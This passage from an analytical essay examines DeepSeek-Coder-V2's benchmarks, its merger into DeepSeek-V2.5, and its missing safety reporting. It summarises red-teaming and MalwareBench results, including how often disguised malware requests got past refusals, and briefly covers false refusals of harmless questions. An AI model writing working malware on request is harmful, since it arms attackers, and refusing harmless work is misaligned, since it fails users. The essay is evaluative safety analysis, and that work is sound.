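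Alignment is another source of differences, since the comparison covers only finished chat models. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V2 Chat lists scores for two versions with the same pre-training, one after fine-tuning and one after further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lowered C-Eval from 80.9 to 78.0, BBH from 81.3 to 79.7, CMMLU from 82.4 to 81.6 and MMLU from 78.4 to 77.8. Zhu and colleagues used the version after reinforcement learning for their comparison. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's C-Eval score of 79.4 is 1.4 points above that version's but 1.5 points below the fine-tuned version's. Changes of a point or two on these exams are thus weak evidence about the effect of the code data.

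The comparison model was also slightly out of date. Its scores match those of the original DeepSeek-V2 Chat, but according to DeepSeek's change log, the 17 May version had raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 63.9% to 77.6%. Zhu and colleagues report no IFEval score for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The claim to customers that it was "on par with" the May version therefore lacks published support on instruction following, which the update improved and which Zhu and colleagues name as their model's main weakness.

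Testing the 30% natural-language share directly would have required several training runs with different shares, which would be very expensive at full size. But Zhu and colleagues did train 1-billion-parameter models on one to two trillion tokens to check the quality of their code data. Similar small runs with 10%, 30% and 50% natural language would have given at least a rough answer.

### The merger into DeepSeek-V2.5

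DeepSeek's later releases help to separate the effects of pre-training and alignment. In its September 2024 announcement of DeepSeek-V2.5, DeepSeek (2024) explains that in June it replaced the base model of DeepSeek-V2 Chat with that of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to produce DeepSeek-V2-0628. Within two weeks of launching the code model, the company was running its general chatbot on the same code-heavy base, so it evidently believed its own claim that general abilities had been kept.

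With the new base, the general model's BBH score rose from 79.7 to 83.4 and its Arena-Hard score from 41.6 to 68.3, according to DeepSeek's 0628 model card. These scores are close to DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 83.9 and 65.0, even though the two models were aligned differently, so the base probably accounts for most of the gains. The card also lists a 13.8-point gain on IFEval for the 0628 version, but it came from the May update, before the change of base. The card has no scores for TriviaQA or NaturalQuestions, the two tests on which the code model had lost the most.

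DeepSeek also updated the code model in July. The first two columns below come from Zhu and colleagues, and the other three from Ollama's DeepSeek-V2.5 page.

| Test | DeepSeek-V2 Chat (May) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Instruct (June) | DeepSeek-V2-0628 | 0724 version | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 41.6 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.5 |
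| MT-Bench | 8.97 | 8.77 | 8.85 | 8.91 | 9.02 |
| AlignBench | 7.91 | 7.84 | 7.88 | 7.91 | 8.04 |

The 0724 version scored close to the updated general model, slightly ahead on two tests and slightly behind on the other two. Because both models had the same base, the closeness shows only that DeepSeek had aligned them about equally well for conversation, not that code training did no harm to general abilities.

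The code model's own change between June and July is more informative. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 7.6 points, and its AlignBench score returned to DeepSeek-V2 Chat's original level. DeepSeek attributes the improvement in general capabilities to "alignment optimization". This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that the June model's small deficits in conversation came from its alignment stage, and suggests they were fairly easy to fix.

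On 5 September 2024 DeepSeek merged the two lines into DeepSeek-V2.5, which beat both predecessors on all four tests. In coding, the merged model differed slightly from the 0724 version, scoring higher on HumanEval (89 against 87.2) but lower on a human-checked version of SWE-bench (16.8 against 19). DeepSeek kept the old service names for compatibility, so requests for "deepseek-coder" and "deepseek-chat" after that date went to the same model.

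## What is known about the model's safety

The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Technical Report compares the model with DeepSeek-V2 Chat on fourteen tests, none of which measures safety. The word "safety" does not occur in its 19 pages. The report does not discuss misuse or describe any red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model before its release. It also reports no tests of whether the model declines harmful requests, produces toxic language or writes code with security holes.

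One of the fourteen tests, AlignBench, measures the quality of chat answers in Chinese. Its name could mislead someone skimming the results, but a good score is not evidence about whether the model would help someone write ransomware.

The model card doesn't provide the missing safety information. The card for the base version repeats the introduction by Zhu and colleagues, then gives download links, sample code, the licence and an email address. The European Open Source AI Index describes the card for the 0724 version as mainly inference and licensing information. The licence adds little, since its Attachment A has no item on malware.

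According to the base card, DeepSeek released both sizes in a Base and an Instruct version. Only the Instruct versions went through the alignment stage, so the Base models lack any tendency to decline requests that the Instruct versions may have learned there. Anyone can download the Base models too. They are harder to use, but a user with some skill can fine-tune them on instructions they choose.

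### What the data filters remove

Zhu and colleagues describe their filters for training data in some detail. They dropped code files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters, files with any line over 1,000 characters, and files in which letters made up less than a quarter of the text. They kept a web page's source file only if its visible text made up at least 20% of the file and was at least 100 characters long. Files in JSON and YAML, two formats for storing data and settings, had to be between 50 and 5,000 characters long. They also removed near-duplicates. To collect web text, they started from sites such as StackOverflow and trained a classifier to find similar pages.

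These rules all concern quality or relevance. A tidy 200-line keylogger in Python would pass all of them, and so would a 300-character settings file containing a company's database password, because its length is within the permitted range. Public code on GitHub includes both kinds of file, and Zhu and colleagues mention no scan for malware, passwords or personal data. They call their account of the rules brief, so DeepSeek may have done more than they describe. But DeepSeek acknowledges in the licence that the model may contain personal information, so it evidently didn't count on having removed it all.

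Whether DeepSeek should have filtered malware out of the training data is debatable. Security researchers publish malicious code so that others can learn to detect it, and a model trained without any exploits would probably be worse at spotting them. There is no similar argument for training on leaked passwords.

### What other code-model reports contained

In August 2023, ten months before the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 report, Meta published a paper on a code model that included several pages on safety. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built much like DeepSeek's, by further training a general model, Llama 2, on code. For the Instruct version, Meta reused Llama 2's instruction data, which included examples of safe answers to harmful requests.

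Meta then held three red-teaming exercises on Code Llama with 25 employees, including specialists in malware and in attacking computer systems. The exercises revealed a problem that is particularly difficult for code models. Code Llama refused to write ransomware, but when asked for a script to encrypt every file in the user's home directory, it wrote one. Someone making a secure backup could make the same request and would need much the same script.

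Rozière and colleagues also used Llama 2's safety reward model to score answers to the red-teamers' requests for malicious code. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer than ChatGPT's, but the comparison probably favors Code Llama because the reward model and much of the fine-tuning data came from the Llama 2 project. The standard tests are easier to interpret. Fine-tuning raised the 34-billion-parameter model's share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 34.64% to 47.37%. It also cut the share of toxic output on another test from 17.62% to zero. The same table includes the 67.20% TruthfulQA score of Llama 2 Chat at that size, so readers could see that the code model was much less truthful than its general counterpart.

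The paper also reports drawbacks of safety training. The red-teamers found a few false refusals, such as trouble with the harmless question "Can you tell me how to kill a process?" (a process is a running program). Rozière and colleagues also state that longer fine-tuning tended to degrade coding performance, because their instruction data prioritised safety. Their HumanEval scores suggest that the effect was uneven. After instruction tuning, the 34-billion-parameter model fell from 48.8% to 41.5%, while the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 36.0% to 42.7%.

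Some of Meta's malware specialists doubted that any of this mattered much. One pointed out that malicious scripts and finished malware are easy to find online, and that advanced malware was beyond the models of the time. This is a reasonable argument for not worrying about Code Llama, but a weaker one for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which scored 90.2% on HumanEval, more than twice the score of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama Instruct model. The specialists would have needed to reassess the risk for the newer model.

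Four months before DeepSeek's report, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also tested for insecure code, using 40 programming scenarios in C and Python that each invite a particular security flaw. The researchers sampled 25 programs per scenario and counted how many of the valid ones contained the flaw. They noted that StarCoder2 wrote more working code than its predecessor, and that working programs are more likely to be open to attack. Zhu and colleagues cite both this report and Meta's, and used both families of models as baselines, so they had examples of such tests available.

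### DeepSeek's figures for V2.5

DeepSeek published safety results less than three months after the code model's report. Its 5 September 2024 announcement of DeepSeek-V2.5, the merged model, gives two figures each for that model and for DeepSeek-V2-0628, its general chat model from June.

| Model | Overall safety score (higher is better) | Safety spillover rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-0628 | 74.4% | 11.3% |
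| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 82.6% | 4.6% |

The spillover rate is how often safety measures affect normal queries. A model can get a high safety score by refusing a lot, but that would raise its spillover rate, so it is useful to have both numbers. V2.5 improved on both. If the safety score is the share of test cases handled safely, failures fell by about a third, from 25.6% to 17.4%.

This table omits the 0724 version of the code model, the other half of the merger, although DeepSeek included it in the comparisons of general ability and coding. The figures for V2-0628 can't be applied to it. The two models had the same base, but DeepSeek aligned them separately, and refusals depend heavily on alignment. Both test sets are also internal, and DeepSeek doesn't say how many prompts they contain, who judged the answers or whether any prompts asked for code.

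Still, the table shows that by September DeepSeek had a way of measuring safety and was willing to publish the results. DeepSeek also writes that balancing safety and helpfulness had been a "key focus" of its development. It may well have tested the code model internally and left the results out of the report.

### How often the model refuses to write malware

The best outside evidence on the code model comes from a paper published a year later, *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MalwareBench, a set of 320 requests for malicious code. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) judged whether each response was a refusal and graded the others from 1 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 4 (well-developed code that fulfilled the request).

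In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five other language models classify the requests, and the panel judged that over 99% asked for working software rather than an explanation of how an attack works. In that respect, the requests are a fair test of a code model. Young and Moody argue that a code model should refuse more often than a general chatbot, because a single failure to refuse can produce a program that runs as written.

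The table shows results for seven of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested on direct requests. The average score counts each refusal as 0. The last column shows the average grade of only the requests a model answered, which is its average score divided by the share of requests it answered.

| Model | Direct requests refused | Average grade of the answers it gave (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
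| CodeLlama-70B | 89.69% | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.25% | 3.7 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 70.31% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 0724 version | 69.69% | 4.0 |
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 65.63% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.38% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.31% | 4.0 |

DeepSeek's code model refused 223 of 320 requests, two fewer than o1-preview. When Li and colleagues disguised the requests, it refused 53.64%, compared with 43.35% for DeepSeek-V2 Chat and 32.58% for Lite.

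The updated model refused more than two-thirds of plain requests for malware. This is better than the technical report would lead one to expect, since Zhu and colleagues describe rewards only for correct code and mathematics. The model perhaps learned to refuse from the general instruction data or from the July update. The report's silence about safeguards therefore does not prove that the model has none.

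Documentation did not reliably indicate how often other models would refuse either. Li and colleagues credit CodeLlama-70B's high refusal rate to safety data inherited from Llama 2, which fits Meta's account. But the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama refused only 54.38% of prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B, also from Meta, refused only about a quarter. Li and colleagues suspect that Meta's engineers came to rely on separate filters around the newer models and paid less attention to the models themselves.

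The last column is less reassuring, because the 0724 version's responses to the 97 requests it did not refuse earned almost the maximum grade. A judge therefore considered nearly all of them complete, working malware. Li and colleagues don't report running the programs, so some may have been broken. But a user who got a refusal could have tried the same request again or moved on to another, for free on a downloaded copy.

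One serious problem with the measurements is that refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish models that decline to write malware from those that are unable to. CodeGen, a tiny model, "refused" almost as many requests as DeepSeek's model. Its answers earned an average grade of 1.5, so it was mostly failing to write anything useful, and the judges apparently counted many of its failures as refusals. This problem matters much less for the 0724 version, which is good at coding and did very well on the requests it accepted.

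The judges also disagreed on the disguised requests, with estimated refusal rates ranging from 48% to 61% for the 0724 version and from 19% to 53% for Lite. Li and colleagues checked the judges against human labels on 300 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the humans about refusals 90% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini only 74%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were responses it wrongly labeled as refusals, which raises all the averages for disguised requests.

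The direct results probably come from one verdict per request rather than an average across the three judges. All twelve published rates correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 320, which such averages would rarely do. Li and colleagues don't say which judge gave the verdict or how they combined the three.

The comparison with DeepSeek-V2 Chat is also weaker than the ten-point gap suggests. Li and colleagues give no direct-request results for that model, so only the disguised requests can be compared. All three judges put the code model ahead, by 6 to 13 points, but more than half of the lead comes from one of the eleven disguises, which the code model refused every time. Without that disguise, the lead shrinks to about 4.5 points. The model may have learned to reject that wording, whatever the request. MalwareBench has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model would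 also have rejected innocent questions in the same form.

These results don't show how the model behaved when DeepSeek released it in June. The direct results are for the July update (0724), and DeepSeek worked on alignment between the two releases. One table for the disguised requests gives no version date for the large code model, but it is probably also the 0724 version. Lite's training recipe is closer to that of the June release, and Lite refused much less, but its size could explain that, as it may for the smaller CodeLlama. I would guess that the June model refused a fair share of plain requests for malware, but I wouldn't estimate a rate.

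### Security holes in ordinary code

Most users will never ask for malware, so they are more likely to be harmed by working code with security vulnerabilities. The reward for correct code did not discourage such vulnerabilities if the code passed its tests. A search found no independent measurement of how often DeepSeek-Coder-V2 writes vulnerable code, so the nearest evidence comes from other DeepSeek models.

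Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, tested the older DeepSeek-Coder-33B on 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages, using prompts without security advice. A scanner checked the code for known dangerous patterns and passed 69.59% of the programs, a typical result among the study's four other open models, which scored between 68% and 73%. Results varied more by programming language than by model. DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 87% in Python and 60% in C.

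These figures are rough. Datta and colleagues counted incomplete answers as insecure, which makes the models look worse, but their scanner detects only certain patterns, so it misses other flaws and makes the models look better. When they showed the models the scanner's findings and asked for up to three revisions, the average pass rate across the five models rose from 70.74% to 79.43%.

Newer DeepSeek models also wrote insecure code. *BaxBench* (2025) tests the server side of web applications and counts flaws only in programs that pass all their functional tests. It found one type of flaw in every working DeepSeek-V3 program that could have had it, and in 91% of R1's. A general security reminder in the prompt left V3's rate at 100% and cut R1's to 77%. Both models were trained differently from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so these rates don't apply to it. But they make it very unlikely that DeepSeek-Coder-V2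 wrote secure code by default, so users have good reason to review its output for security flaws.

### DeepSeek's later safety reporting

DeepSeek's reporting improved after 2024, but slowly. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment of R1, gives the company credit for naming the risks it considered and for describing training to reduce harm. It gives no credit for measuring those risks, disclosing outside testers, showing that the training worked or setting limits on acceptable risk. The risk-measurement item requires results at the time of release, so the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published eight months later could not have earned that point.
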